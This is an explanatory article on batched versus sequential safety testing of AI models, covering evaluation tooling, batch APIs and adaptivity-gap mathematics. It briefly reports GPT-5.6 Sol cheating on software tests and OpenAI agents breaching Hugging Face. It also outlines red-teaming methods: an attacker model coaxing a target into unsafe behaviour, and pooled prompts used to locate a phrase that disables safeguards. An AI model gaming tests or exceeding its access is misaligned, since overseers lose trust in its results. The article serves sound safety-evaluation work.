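# Batched and Sequential Safety Testing of AI Models: What Is Lost When Results Cannot Guide Later Queries

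## Queries, batches and rounds in a safety test

In a safety test of an AI model, a tester sends inputs to the model and checks whether any of its outputs or actions are unsafe by a stated standard. AI companies test their models before release, and government institutes and independent evaluators run their own tests. A tester can send inputs one at a time, reading each answer before choosing the next input, or send hundreds or thousands together. Sending them together saves time and often money, but no answer can influence any other input in the same group, so a tester who finds a weakness cannot follow it up until all the group's answers have come back. How much this matters varies widely between tests, and sometimes it does not matter at all.

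### From the first query to the report

A query is one test case. It may be a single prompt, such as a request for instructions to make a poison, or an agent task, in which a model takes many steps using tools such as a web browser. The target model is the model or agent whose safety is being tested.

The tester first chooses queries by writing them by hand, taking them from a published benchmark, having another model generate them, or drawing them at random from a stated distribution such as a log of real user requests. The target model then answers each query or carries out each task. A judge, often a program or another model but sometimes a person, checks the result against a rubric. Any output or action that is unsafe under the rubric is a failure, and the failure rate is the share of queries from a stated distribution that lead to a failure. Finally, the tester reports the results to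 whoever has to act on them.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, develops the open-source framework *Inspect* with Meridian Labs. Inspect follows the same steps and comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations. An example in *Early Stopping*, a page of Inspect's documentation, builds a test from a dataset of queries (which Inspect calls "samples"), a solver that puts each query to the target model, a scorer that acts as judge, and a number of epochs, which sets how many times each query is repeated.

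The judge's rules can greatly change a test result. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A time horizon is roughly the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR found that the estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, and it ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR was measuring capability, but a failure rate depends on its rubric in the same way. Reporting was also constrained, because OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before it appeared.

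### One batch, several rounds, or one query at a time

A batch is a set of queries the tester chooses before seeing any of their results. A round is one cycle of choosing a batch, running it and reading the results. In a one-batch test, which the technical literature calls non-adaptive, the tester chooses every query in advance. In a sequential test, called fully adaptive, the tester may use all earlier results to choose each query.

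Most real tests fall between fully batched and fully sequential. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that covers the whole range. Its queries are statistical questions about a dataset, but the definition also works for queries sent to a model. The definition applies to a sequence of queries q₁, …, qₖ with answers a₁, …, aₖ.

- The sequence is non-adaptive if the analyst chooses all the queries in advance, independently of the answers.
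- It is fully adaptive if the choice of each query qⱼ depends on everything before it, that is, on q₁, a₁, …, qⱼ₋₁, aⱼ₋₁.
- It is r-round adaptive if it splits into r batches, each non-adaptive within itself.

A one-batch test has one round (r = 1), and a sequential test of k queries has k rounds (r = k). In a test of 1,000 queries in four rounds of 250 (r = 4), the tester can use the first 250 results to choose queries 251 to 500, but query 400 cannot depend on the result of query 399 because both are in the same round.

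The number of queries in a test measures work, and the number of rounds measures waiting, since the queries within a round can run side by side. Liu and colleagues give the example of an analysis with 400 independent questions and a last one built from all 400 answers, which makes 401 queries but only two rounds. *Sharp Two-Round Adaptivity and Round Hierarchies for Semantic Regular Expressions* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also counts both, for text-matching problems in which a language model or a human annotator has to answer each query.

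Whether a test is batched or sequential depends on which results the tester had seen when choosing each query, not on when the queries were run. A tester who works through a fixed list one query at a time for a week has still run a one-batch test.

A stopping rule, stated in advance, ends a test when the results so far meet a condition. A staged audit runs in a few rounds, and the auditors decide between rounds whether and how to continue. The adaptivity gap is the ratio of what the best sequential test achieves to what the best one-batch or batched test achieves on the same problem. Engineers also use "batch" in a different sense, for a group of requests that a processor handles together for speed.

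### Where batches come from

Testers often run queries in batches without intending to, partly because evaluation software runs queries in parallel by default. UK AISI's *Parallelism* explains that one such tool, Inspect, normally loads the full dataset at the start and runs many samples at once, with limits to avoid overloading the tester's machine or the model provider. According to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*, Inspect by default starts with 20 simultaneous requests to a model, increases to at most 100 while the provider keeps up, and cuts the number by a fifth when the provider signals a rate limit. Agent tasks can face a tighter limit because each may need its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. For sandboxes made with Docker, a common tool, the default limit is two per processor, so a 16-processor machine can run 32 such tasks at a time.

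None of this requires a test to run as one batch. Inspect has a hook that runs before each sample and can skip it based on the scores so far, which permits early stopping. But the hook can only remove queries from an existing list, so it cannot write a new one in response to a surprising failure.

Lower prices also encourage testers to use batches. Model providers sell a slower service in which the tester submits a list of requests and collects the answers later. Anthropic's *Batch processing*, OpenAI's *Batch API* and Google's *Batch API* all list a price of half the standard rate and include evaluations among the intended uses.

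| Provider | Turnaround | Size limit | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most batches within 1 hour | 100,000 requests or 256 MB | Unprocessed requests expire at 24 hours, free of charge |
| OpenAI | Within 24 hours, often sooner | 50,000 requests or 200 MB | OpenAI cancels unfinished requests at 24 hours and returns the completed ones |
| Google | Target of 24 hours, usually much quicker | 2 GB input file | The job expires after 48 hours with no results |

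Under Anthropic's terms, a tester cannot modify a batch after submitting it, only cancel it and start again. Anthropic also releases results only when every request has finished or 24 hours have passed, so the tester cannot see a failure that occurs in the first minute until then. Ignoring the time needed to judge results, a tester with one week gets seven rounds if each batch takes a full day, and in principle 168 if each takes an hour.

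Judging the results of a test can easily take longer than running it, especially when people must read long records of what an agent did. In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers investigated a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total, and that the volume of material led them to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. They were studying past events and had no queries to choose, but anyone who tests agents on long tasks faces a similar choice between slow human verdicts and quick verdicts that deserve less trust.

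Outside testers may also have the model for only a short time. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order with a voluntary framework under which the US government may vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). In the Reuters text in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, the 30 days end at release to trusted partners, which would come earlier. If each round of running, judging and planning takes five days, 30 days allow six rounds. Some arrangements are longer, and Apollo Research, another evaluator, is to work inside OpenAI for four months. But evaluations are generally growing longer and more expensive while release cycles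 leave less time to run them, according to UK AISI's *Optimal stopping*.

### Effective batch size

Many tests have no visible batches. Queries go out in a steady stream, verdicts come back some hours behind them, and the tester uses each verdict as soon as it arrives. This is asynchronous testing, and it can look fully sequential. It has a batch size all the same. The effective batch size is the number of queries launched between the start of a query and the first use of its result:

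effective batch size ≈ queries launched per hour × hours from launch to usable verdict

A tester who sends 20 queries an hour and waits six hours for each verdict will send about 120 queries before the first verdict arrives. The tester can't use the results of any of these queries to choose the others, just as if all 120 had been sent in a single batch. Query 121 can draw on one verdict, and query 240 on 120. If the tester instead waited for all of the first 120 verdicts before sending query 121, that query could draw on all of them, but the tester would send nothing for about six hours.

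The delay also limits how many discoveries can build on one another. Sending 480 queries at this pace takes a day, and the longest chain in which each query uses the verdict on the one before it has only four queries (for instance, queries 1, 121, 241 and 361), the same as in a four-round test.

The same arithmetic applies to evaluation software. Suppose an Inspect run is at its default limit of 100 simultaneous requests, each query is a single prompt, and a program judges each answer immediately. Around 100 other queries then start between the launch of any one query and its verdict. If a tester fixes the limit at 100 for a dataset of 100 queries, all of them can start at once, leaving none for the skipping hook to skip. Providers' batch interfaces raise the number much further. According to UK AISI's *Batch Mode*, Inspect by default puts 100 requests in each batch and allows 50 batches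 to be pending with a provider at once, or 5,000 requests if no other limit applies first.

### Adaptation inside a conversation

A single query can be a multi-turn conversation. Suppose a tester writes 500 scenarios, and in each one an attacker model instructed to coax the target model into unsafe behaviour talks to it for up to 20 turns. The attacker reads every reply and changes its approach when the target model refuses. This is still a one-batch test of 500 queries if the tester fixed the scenarios and the attacker's instructions beforehand and no conversation draws on the outcome of another.

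A one-round test of 500 conversations becomes a two-round test if the tester reads the first 100, notices that the target model gives way when the attacker poses as a colleague, and rewrites the other 400 to test that weakness further. Batching removes this kind of adaptation between test cases.

Batch interfaces slow down long conversations. When the tester's own software runs the conversation, each turn depends on the previous reply, which arrives only when its batch finishes. At an hour per batch, the target model's 20 turns take 20 hours. UK AISI warns that agent tasks in this mode can take many hours or days. Anthropic's service avoids part of the delay by running some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, so that a model can take several steps within one request. Faster turns shorten the test, but they don't let the tester use the results of one conversation to guide another.

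### Finding, measuring and deciding

What a tester loses by batching queries depends on the purpose of the test, which may be to find failures, measure a failure rate, or reach a pass or fail decision.

A tester looking for failures wants examples of unsafe behaviour, preferably of many kinds, so that developers can fix them. One failure in 10,000 queries may be the most valuable result of the test. The tester can choose queries by any method, including hunches.

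Measuring a failure rate is stricter, because the queries have to represent a stated distribution and the result is a number with a margin of error. UK AISI describes the usual practice as setting the sample size (the number of tasks times the number of repetitions) before the run begins.

To decide whether a model passes, the tester compares the results with a threshold. In its system card for the GPT-5.6 models, a report on their risks before deployment, OpenAI treats all three models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but judges that none reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Making a pass or fail decision may require far less precision than measuring the failure rate. If the limit is a failure rate of 1% and 30 of the first 200 randomly drawn queries fail, the target model has clearly failed, even though its true rate could be anywhere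 from about 10% to 20%.

One test often has to serve more than one of these purposes, and they can conflict. Suppose the target model fails on 12 of 100 randomly drawn queries in the first round. The tester works out what the 12 have in common and aims the second round at that weakness, and the model fails on 60 of the next 100 queries. The second round works well as a search for failures, but its 60% failure rate is not an estimate of how often the model fails on the original distribution.

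## When earlier answers would have changed later questions

If the tester who found 12 failures in the first round had drawn all 200 queries at random in advance, they would probably have found about 24 failures instead of 72. Feedback doesn't always help this much, and in some tests it doesn't help at all. To calculate how much it helps, the tester has to specify what is unknown about the model and how the results will be used.

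### Measuring the loss

Let S be the target model's safety profile, meaning how it would respond to every query the tester could send. The tester doesn't know S but has prior beliefs about it. A plan is a rule that chooses each query based on the results available at that point. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) represents such a plan as a decision tree. Each node is a query, each branch is a possible result, and each path from the root to a leaf is one complete run of the test. In a one-batch test, all nodes at the same depth have the same query because results can't change later queries.

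One way to score a plan is by how much its results A reveal about S. This is the mutual information between the two, measured in bits:

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the entropy of S, which measures the tester's uncertainty before the test, and H(S | A) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. If S has 1,000 equally likely values, H(S) is log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. A yes/no answer can remove at most one bit on average.

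The other way is to score the decision the tester makes at the end, such as whether to release the model. If u(d, S) is how good decision d turns out to be when the profile is S, the value of a plan is

V = E[ max over d of E[ u(d, S) | A ] ]

For each possible set of results, the tester chooses the decision with the highest expected value, and V is the average of these values over all possible sets of results. The loss from batching is V for the best sequential plan minus V for the best batched plan with the same number of queries.

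However the results are scored, the best sequential plan is at least as good as the best batched plan, because a sequential tester may ignore the results and work through a fixed list. This is true only of the best plans. A tester who follows hunches from one query to the next can easily do worse than one with a well-designed list. The comparison also leaves out the time spent waiting for results.

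The adaptivity gap expresses the same comparison as a ratio. When a lower score is better, as with the number of queries needed to reach an answer, the one-batch score is divided by the sequential score, so that a gap of 1 always means feedback doesn't help and a larger gap means it helps more. Golovin and Krause define the gap for a class of problems as the largest ratio for any problem in it, so a theorem that proves a large gap shows that batching does badly on some problem in the class, though it may lose little on others.

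### A boundary on a severity scale

Suppose a tester has 999 prompts ordered from mild to extreme pressure. The model withstands every prompt before some boundary and fails on every prompt after it. The boundary may lie before the first prompt, between any two neighbours or after the last, and we assume these 1,000 positions are equally likely. Each query shows whether the boundary lies before or after that prompt.

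In a one-batch test, the tester has to send all 999 prompts to be sure of locating the boundary. If the tester leaves out prompt 400, for example, the results will be the same whether the boundary is just before or just after it.

A sequential tester starts with prompt 500. If the model fails, the boundary is in the lower half, so the next query is prompt 250. If it withstands the prompt, the next query is 750. Each answer halves the range, and since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten queries are enough. No other method could do much better, because the average number of yes/no questions needed is at least the entropy in bits. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) takes this standard result as its starting point.

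In each of several rounds, the tester can send k queries at once, spaced evenly over the remaining range. The queries divide that range into k + 1 segments, and the answers show which segment contains the boundary. After r rounds the tester can distinguish (k + 1)^r positions, so (k + 1)^r must be at least 1,000.

| Rounds | Queries per round | Total queries | Ratio to fully sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
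| 1 | 999 | 999 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Pausing once to read results cuts the number of queries from 999 to 62. Further pauses save much less. Li and colleagues prove that one family of their text-matching problems follows the same pattern: the number of queries grows in proportion to R·E^(1/R) for R rounds and E relevant answers.

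The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Suppose the tester can make only ten queries. Ten queries sent in one batch divide the scale into 11 segments of about 91 positions each and supply log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Ten queries sent one at a time supply all 9.97 bits. The gap is therefore a factor of about 2.9 in information, compared with a factor of about 100 in the number of queries needed for certainty.

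The advantage of sequential testing also depends on what the developers need to decide. If they only want to know whether the model withstands prompt 500, one query is enough and neither kind of test has an advantage. But if they want to place a filter as close to the boundary as possible, ten queries in one batch leave an average error of about 23 positions, while ten sequential queries let them place it exactly.

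Golovin and Krause use the same kind of boundary to prove a general lower bound. They take n ordered items and n + 1 equally likely thresholds, and they count the queries in a fixed list only until the threshold is identified, as though the tester could stop there. Identifying the threshold requires querying the items on both sides of it (or the one item beside it, at either end of the scale). After n/4 queries, the chance that the list has reached any given item next to the threshold is at most about a quarter, so the chance that it has reached at least one of the two is at most a half. The search therefore continues past n/4 queries with probability at least one half, and the average number of queries is at least n/8. Binary search needs on the order of log n queries, so the adaptivity gap is at least of order n/log n.

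For 999 prompts, this bound means a fixed list would need at least about 125 queries on average, even if the tester could stop at the right moment, while binary search needs ten. Li and colleagues show that a gap of this order is about as large as exact yes/no problems allow in their setting. If E is the number of queries whose answers can affect the outcome, the largest possible ratio approaches E/log₂ E as E grows. A decision tree that is d queries deep has room for at most 2ᵈ − 1 different queries, so to fit all E, even a sequential tester needs at least log₂(E + 1) queries in the worst case.

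Real models are less orderly than this. A model may fail on prompt 400 but pass on prompt 401, or answer the same prompt differently on a second try.

### Cases with no loss

Suppose a tester wants to estimate a failure rate from a fixed sample of 400 queries drawn independently from a log of user requests. After 100 results the tester knows more about the rate, but the next step is still to draw another query from the log. If the true rate is 5%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points whether the queries are sent together or over 400 days. Batching would lose something if the tester could stop early or shift the draws towards some kinds of request, but a fixed random sample allows neither.

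Feedback can also be worthless when the tester chooses every query deliberately. Consider measurements on a continuous scale, such as a severity score for each of many related topics, and suppose that the true scores follow a joint Gaussian distribution with known correlations and that each measurement adds Gaussian noise of known variance σ². After measuring a set of topics A, the tester's remaining variance about topic v is

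Σ_vv − Σ_vA (Σ_AA + σ²I)⁻¹ Σ_Av

where the Σ terms are prior variances and covariances and I is the identity matrix. The measured scores don't appear in the formula. If two topics each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the noise variance is 0.25, measuring one of them cuts the variance of the other to about 0.49, whether the score came out alarming or reassuring. A tester who wants the smallest total variance can therefore pick the whole set of topics in advance.

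Golovin and Krause rely on this property in a problem about choosing which sensors to read, with data from 46 temperature sensors in a laboratory and 357 traffic sensors along a Californian highway. Their sensors can also fail. The readings don't affect which sensor to choose next, but discovering that a sensor has failed does, because reading its neighbour then becomes more useful. Feedback also matters if the tester wants to find the single worst topic instead of reducing uncertainty about all of them, because a high score is then a reason to look at similar topics next. It also matters when the noise level or the correlations are unknown, since the scores then carry information about the model that the tester is using to plan.

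In a third case, exactly one of N prompts makes the target model fail, and the prompts are unrelated. A safe answer rules out one prompt but doesn't help the tester choose among the rest. A tester who sends m queries finds the failure with probability m/N under any plan that doesn't repeat a prompt. Feedback only allows the tester to stop once the failure is found. With 1,000 prompts, a sequential tester uses an average of about 500 queries to find the failure and a tester who sends rounds of 100 uses an average of 550, while a one-batch tester needs all 1,000 to be certain of finding it.

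This holds even when some prompts are more suspicious than others. *Twenty Questions with Noise* (Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman, 2012) considers a search through an image, one pixel at a time, for a target that is more likely to be in some pixels than in others. It is best to search from the most probable pixel to the least. Each miss raises the probability of all the remaining pixels but doesn't change their order, so the searcher can write down the whole sequence at the start.

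### Questions about arbitrary sets

A one-batch test on the severity scale takes 999 queries only because each query tests one cut in the scale. Suppose the tester could instead ask whether the boundary lies in any chosen set of positions. The tester numbers the positions from 0 to 999, writes each number with ten binary digits, and asks of each digit, "Is this digit of the boundary's position a one?" All ten questions can be sent together, and the answers give the position, so the adaptivity gap falls from about 100 to 1.

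A sequential tester gains almost nothing from this extra freedom, because repeatedly halving the range already takes only ten queries. This can hold even when some answers are wrong. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) studies a guessing game in which up to a fixed number of answers may be false, and presents near-optimal sequential strategies that use only questions of the form "is x at most c?". Being limited to threshold questions therefore severely handicaps a one-batch tester but barely affects a sequential one.

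No ordinary prompt reveals whether a model's boundary lies at an odd-numbered position, but a tester who can combine several suspects in one query can ask something close to a question about an arbitrary set. Suppose a developer suspects that one of 1,000 phrases switches off a model's safeguards, and any number of phrases can go into one prompt without interfering with each other. A failure then means that the prompt contains the trigger. If the developer numbers the phrases in binary, ten prompts suffice, each containing the phrases with a 1 in a particular digit, and the developer can write them all beforehand.

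Group testing goes back to 1943, when Robert Dorfman proposed a way to screen US military draftees for syphilis. In the first round, the laboratory tests pooled blood samples. In the second, it tests each man in the positive pools individually. If 1% of the men are infected and each pool holds ten samples, screening 1,000 men takes about 196 tests on average instead of 1,000.

Fixed designs are harder when there are several triggers, because a failed prompt could contain one trigger or more. If phrases 1 and 2 are both triggers, the prompts for the last two binary digits fail, just as they would if phrase 3 were the only trigger. A sequential tester avoids this confusion by halving the set of suspects until one trigger is isolated, then removing it and starting again. For five triggers among 1,000 phrases, this takes at most 50 prompts. No method can guarantee finding all five in fewer than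 43, because there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five phrases and 42 yes/no answers cannot distinguish that many.

*Adaptive group testing as channel coding with feedback* (2012) reports that identifying K defective items among N with certainty takes on the order of K log N tests with sequential testing, but at least on the order of K² log N/log K with a fixed design. The fixed design therefore needs more tests by a factor of at least order K/log K, which grows with the number of defectives. Much of this gap comes from requiring certainty. If the tester accepts a small chance of error and defectives are rare, a fixed design needs at most a constant factor more tests than a sequential one. *Optimal group testing* (2019) gives a two-stage scheme that, for large problems, needs essentially no more tests than the best adaptive scheme.

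### When answers can be wrong

Judges make mistakes, and one might expect feedback to matter more when they do, since a sequential tester can go back and check a doubtful answer. For one important class of problems this turns out to be false. Jedynak and colleagues study a search for a target at an unknown point on a continuous scale. Each question asks whether the target lies in some set, and noise of a known kind corrupts the answer. They prove that a question can reduce the expected entropy by at most C bits, where C is the capacity of the noisy channel between the true answer and the reported one. If each answer is wrong with probability ε, then

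C = 1 − h(ε), where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

When one answer in five is wrong, C is about 0.28 bits, so shrinking the range about a thousandfold (ten bits) takes about 36 questions.

Two different plans reach this limit. In probabilistic bisection, the searcher updates the probabilities after each answer and then asks whether the target lies below the current median, so this plan needs feedback. In what Jedynak and colleagues call the dyadic policy, the searcher chooses every question beforehand. With a uniform prior and equal error rates for both answers, the first question covers one half of the range, the next covers one half of each half, and so on, much as in the binary-digit scheme. Each question then splits the remaining probability evenly, whatever the earlier answers were. The expected loss of entropy is the same under both plans. With equal error rates, entropy falls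 by exactly C at every step under the dyadic policy, whereas under bisection it varies widely around its average in the simulations of Jedynak and colleagues.

Tsiligkaridis, Sadler and Hero (2013), in *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization*, extend the result to several respondents, each with a different known error rate. The questioner may put one question to each in turn, using every answer so far, or question all of them at once. The expected loss of entropy is the same, namely the sum of the respondents' capacities. Their explanation starts from the chain rule for mutual information:

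I(X; Y₁, Y₂) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁)

The information in two answers about a target's location is the information in the first plus whatever the second adds once the first is known. A batch loses nothing if the questioner can find one second question that adds as much as possible whichever way the first is answered. For a target equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues give the example of asking whether it lies between 1/8 and 5/8 and whether it lies between 3/8 and 7/8. The target has a one-quarter chance each of lying in both intervals, only the first, only the second, or neither. The intervals have to overlap, because two separate intervals would leave no region where both answers are yes.

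These theorems depend on conditions that safety tests often don't meet. The questioner must be free to ask about sets made of many separate pieces. The target must lie on a continuous scale, and Jedynak and colleagues warn that their arguments don't extend easily to a discrete one. The error rate must also be the same whichever set the question is about, but a model close to its boundary may well fail on only some attempts, which makes queries near the boundary noisier than the rest. *Resolution Limits for the Noisy Non-Adaptive 20 Questions Problem* (2019) derives the best accuracy that fixed plans can reach when the noise varies with the question, but the equality between batched and sequential plans isn't guaranteed in that case.

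Equal information also doesn't guarantee an equally good estimate. Chung, Sadler and colleagues (2016), in *Unequal Error Protection Querying Policies for the Noisy 20 Questions Problem*, point out that a mistake in the first binary digit of a location moves the estimate much further than a mistake in the tenth. With sequential bisection, the mean squared error falls exponentially in the number of questions N. With an earlier fixed plan, which repeated the questions about the leading digits more often, it fell exponentially only in √N. Chung and colleagues constructed a fixed plan whose error falls exponentially in N, as it does under bisection. A batch can therefore compete on accuracy as well, but this plan came from coding theory, and a tester who spreads queries evenly over a scale shouldn't expect the same result.

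### When the next query depends on the answer

A fixed plan loses nothing if the same next query is best after every possible result, since the tester can write that query down in advance. On the severity scale, the best second query depends on the first result. It is prompt 250 if the model fails prompt 500, and prompt 750 if it passes. The answers are strongly correlated, because a failure on prompt 500 implies a failure on every prompt above it.

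Choi, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Information Source Finding in Networks*, studied a noisier problem with the same feature. A rumour has spread through a social network, and an investigator asks people whether they started it and, if not, who told them. In a simulation on a Facebook network, respondents told the truth with probability 0.6 about whether they started the rumour and with probability 0.3 about who told them. The investigator needed about 600 queries to find the source with a probability above 90% when each answer guided the choice of the next person, and more than 4,000 when everyone was chosen in advance. These figures compare two practical algorithms, so the gap between the best possible plans could be larger or smaller.

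Answers can be correlated without the earlier ones changing which questions to ask later. In the Gaussian case, a high score on one topic raises the expected score on related topics but doesn't change which topic to measure next. In a random sample, each failure raises the estimated failure rate, but that estimate can't affect which queries the tester uses because they are chosen at random.

Feedback occasionally helps even when the answers are independent, because one answer can change which others matter. Li and colleagues get their largest gap between sequential and one-batch testing from a construction in which a small set of answers acts as an address, identifying at most one of the remaining answers as relevant. A tester who reads the address first can skip nearly all the other answers, while a one-batch tester has to ask for all of them. The gap is smaller when the task is to choose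 among sensors that may fail independently. Golovin and Krause cite a result by Asadpour and colleagues showing that the best fixed choice still achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected value of the best sequential choice.

A tester trying to learn a model's safety profile will more often be in the rumour investigator's position. Feedback then helps when the answer to one query shifts the odds for others enough to change which query the tester should send next.

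## Searching for failures in batches

A tester looking for failures is usually in that position. A model that fails on one query about forged prescriptions will probably fail on others, so the tester can use a single failure to decide where to look next. Researchers call this kind of search active search. Much of the work on it concerns drug discovery, where a laboratory wants to find as many useful compounds as it can with a limited number of tests.

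### A pool, a budget and a forecast

*Efficient nonmyopic batch active search* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018) sets out the problem for batches. In safety-testing terms, a tester has a pool of n possible queries and can send only T of them. Each query x has a label y, which is 1 if the target model fails on it and 0 if it doesn't. The tester aims to maximize the sum of the labels of the queries sent. Every failure counts the same, even one that closely resembles another.

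The tester also needs a probability model that gives Pr(y = 1 | x, D), the chance that query x leads to a failure given the results so far, D. This model can be quite crude. For their drug data, Jiang and colleagues estimate the probability that y = 1 for each compound from the 100 compounds most similar to it.

A batch policy is a rule that uses D to pick the next b queries. The value of a batch X, if the tester acts as well as possible afterwards, is

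V(X | D) = Σ over x in X of Pr(y = 1 | x, D) + E[ max over X′ of V(X′ | D, Y) ]

where Y stands for the results of batch X, and X′ for the batch after it. The sum is the number of failures the tester expects in this batch. The other term is the number expected later, once the results are in. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) uses the same objective for scientific experiments, and likewise values a batch partly for how its results change the later ones. In the last round there is no "later", so the best batch is simply the b queries most likely to fail. Before that, an unpromising query can be worth sending for what it reveals.

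Nobody can compute the best policy for a problem of realistic size. The number of steps grows like (2n)^(br), where n is the number of queries, b is the batch size and r is the number of rounds left. For 1,000 queries, batches of two and two rounds left, that is about 16 trillion steps. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018), a companion paper by the same group, proves that no polynomial-time policy can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best policy's result on every problem.

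Testers therefore have to approximate. The greedy policy sends the b most suspicious queries in each batch, and according to *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) it tends to get stuck in small regions. Jiang and colleagues propose a planning policy that scores each choice as if the tester would send all the remaining queries together immediately afterwards. They tested it on 500 points scattered over a square, with the targets near the centre and the four corners, and started it from one point at the centre. After 200 queries it had found about 40 more targets than a policy that looked only two steps ahead, which hardly ever reached the corners.

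### Twenty risk categories

Suppose a tester can run 200 queries across 20 risk categories. The model fails 30% of the time in one category and 1% in each of the other 19, and the tester doesn't know which category is weakest.

In a one-batch test with ten queries per category, the expected number of failures is 10 × 0.30 + 190 × 0.01 = 4.9.

Now suppose the tester sends 100 queries first, five per category, and then sends the other 100 to whichever category had the most failures, splitting them evenly if there is a tie. The tester finds 2.45 failures on average in the first round. The weak category shows no failures in its five queries about 17% of the time, and sometimes another category has as many failures or more. On average, 70.3 of the second-round queries go to the weak category, so the second round adds 70.3 × 0.30 + 29.7 × 0.01, or about 21.4 failures. The total is 23.8, nearly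 five times as many as in one batch. A tester who knew the weak category from the start would have found 60 on average.

The gain shrinks quickly as the categories become more alike. In every row below, the one-batch test finds 4.9 failures on average.

| Failure rate in the weakest category | Rate in the other 19 | Share of round two sent to the weakest | Failures found in two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
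| 30% | 1% | 70% | 23.8 |
| 20.5% | 1.5% | 49% | 13.2 |
| 11% | 2% | 25% | 6.7 |
| 2.45% | 2.45% | 5% | 4.9 |

Further down the table, the first round becomes worse at identifying the weakest category, and there is less to gain from identifying it. In the third row, the weakest category still fails more than five times as often as the rest, but five queries per category are too few to identify it reliably.

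A tester who knows the two failure rates but not which category is weak can also calculate how much to trust the first round. Suppose category 7 had one failure in its five queries and no other category had any. The failure multiplies the odds that category 7 is the weak one by 30, while each safe answer multiplies the odds for its category by 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71. The chance that category 7 is the weak one rises from 5% to 69%, and the chance that the next query there fails rises from 2.45% to 21%. With two failures instead of one, the chance that category 7 is the weak one would be 99%.

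### The cost of parallelism

Jiang and colleagues proved that for some active search problems with budget T, the best sequential policy finds at least on the order of b/log T times as many targets as the best policy with batch size b. They call this ratio the "cost of parallelism", and it is an adaptivity gap for this task.

*Efficient Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design* (Jiang, 2020), a doctoral dissertation, gives the full construction. It uses a binary tree T/2 levels deep, in which every node is a query. Each bottom branch leads to a clump of T/2 more queries. Exactly one clump contains only failures, and the others contain only safe queries. The tester finds the failing clump by starting at the top of the tree and going left after each safe result and right after each failure. In a three-level tree, for example, the results safe, fail, safe lead left, right, left to the third of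 eight clumps.

A sequential tester follows the directions and reaches the right clump after T/2 queries. They spend the other T/2 queries collecting failures, so they find more than T/2 in total.

A batch tester has to choose b nodes before learning which way the first of them points. Any node off the correct path says nothing about where the clump is. The tester can guess the path, and how well that works depends on how often the nodes fail. If they failed half the time, a tester could collect plenty of failures in the tree and ignore the clumps. If they almost never failed, the path would run left nearly all the way down and be easy to guess. Jiang sets the rate at p = 100 log T/b, which avoids both. A run of b/10 guessed nodes then lies on the correct path with a probability of at most

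(1 − p)^(b/10) ≈ e^(−10 log T) = 1/T¹⁰

So each batch almost certainly uncovers fewer than b/10 levels of the path, and all T/b batches together uncover fewer than T/10 of the T/2 levels, which leaves the clump hidden. The tester finds only the occasional failures in the tree, about Tp = 100·T·log T/b of them. Dividing T/2 by this number gives the order b/log T in the theorem.

It is hard to imagine a language model built like this. For a budget of 200 queries, the tree has about 10³⁰ nodes. The failing clump is too small a part of the pool for anyone to hit by chance, and a tester has to know nearly the whole path before it helps. A few hundred random queries, by contrast, will probably reveal a real weakness that covers even 1% of a pool. The constants in the proof, taken at face value, also give a ratio of about b/(200 ln T), which for a budget of 10,000 exceeds 1 only when batches are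 larger than about 1,840 queries. The theorem rules out any general guarantee that large batches are safe, but it doesn't show how much a tester would lose by using batches of 100.

### Drugs, alloys and research papers

Jiang and colleagues also measured the loss on real data. In the main experiment, they searched for compounds that bind to a given protein. They used ten proteins, each with 221 to 1,024 active compounds among 100,000 presumed inactive ones. Each search started from one known active compound and had a budget of 500 queries. The figures below are averages over 200 searches.

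| Batch size | Rounds | Found by the greedy policy | Found by the planning policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 269.8 | 295.1 |
| 5 | 100 | 268.1 | 300.8 |
| 25 | 20 | 257.0 | 288.8 |
| 50 | 10 | 240.1 | 281.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 208.2 | 263.5 |

The greedy policy found 23% fewer active compounds with five rounds than with 500, and the planning policy found 11% fewer. Random selection would have found about three active compounds. Five rounds therefore provided most of the benefit of feedback, at least for a tester with a decent measure of similarity between items.

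Jiang and colleagues averaged the results of all the policies they tried and found that the ratio between sequential and batched search rose roughly linearly with batch size, as in their theorem, reaching nearly 1.5 at batches of 100. But that average includes several policies that choose batches badly. The ratio for the planning policy alone is 1.12, so much of the apparent loss from parallelism came from poorly chosen batches rather than missing feedback.

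The planning policy even did slightly better in batches of five than one query at a time. The best sequential policy is at least as good as any batched one, but the planning policy is only an approximation, so it can do better in batches. Jiang and colleagues suspect that having to choose five queries at once made it explore more.

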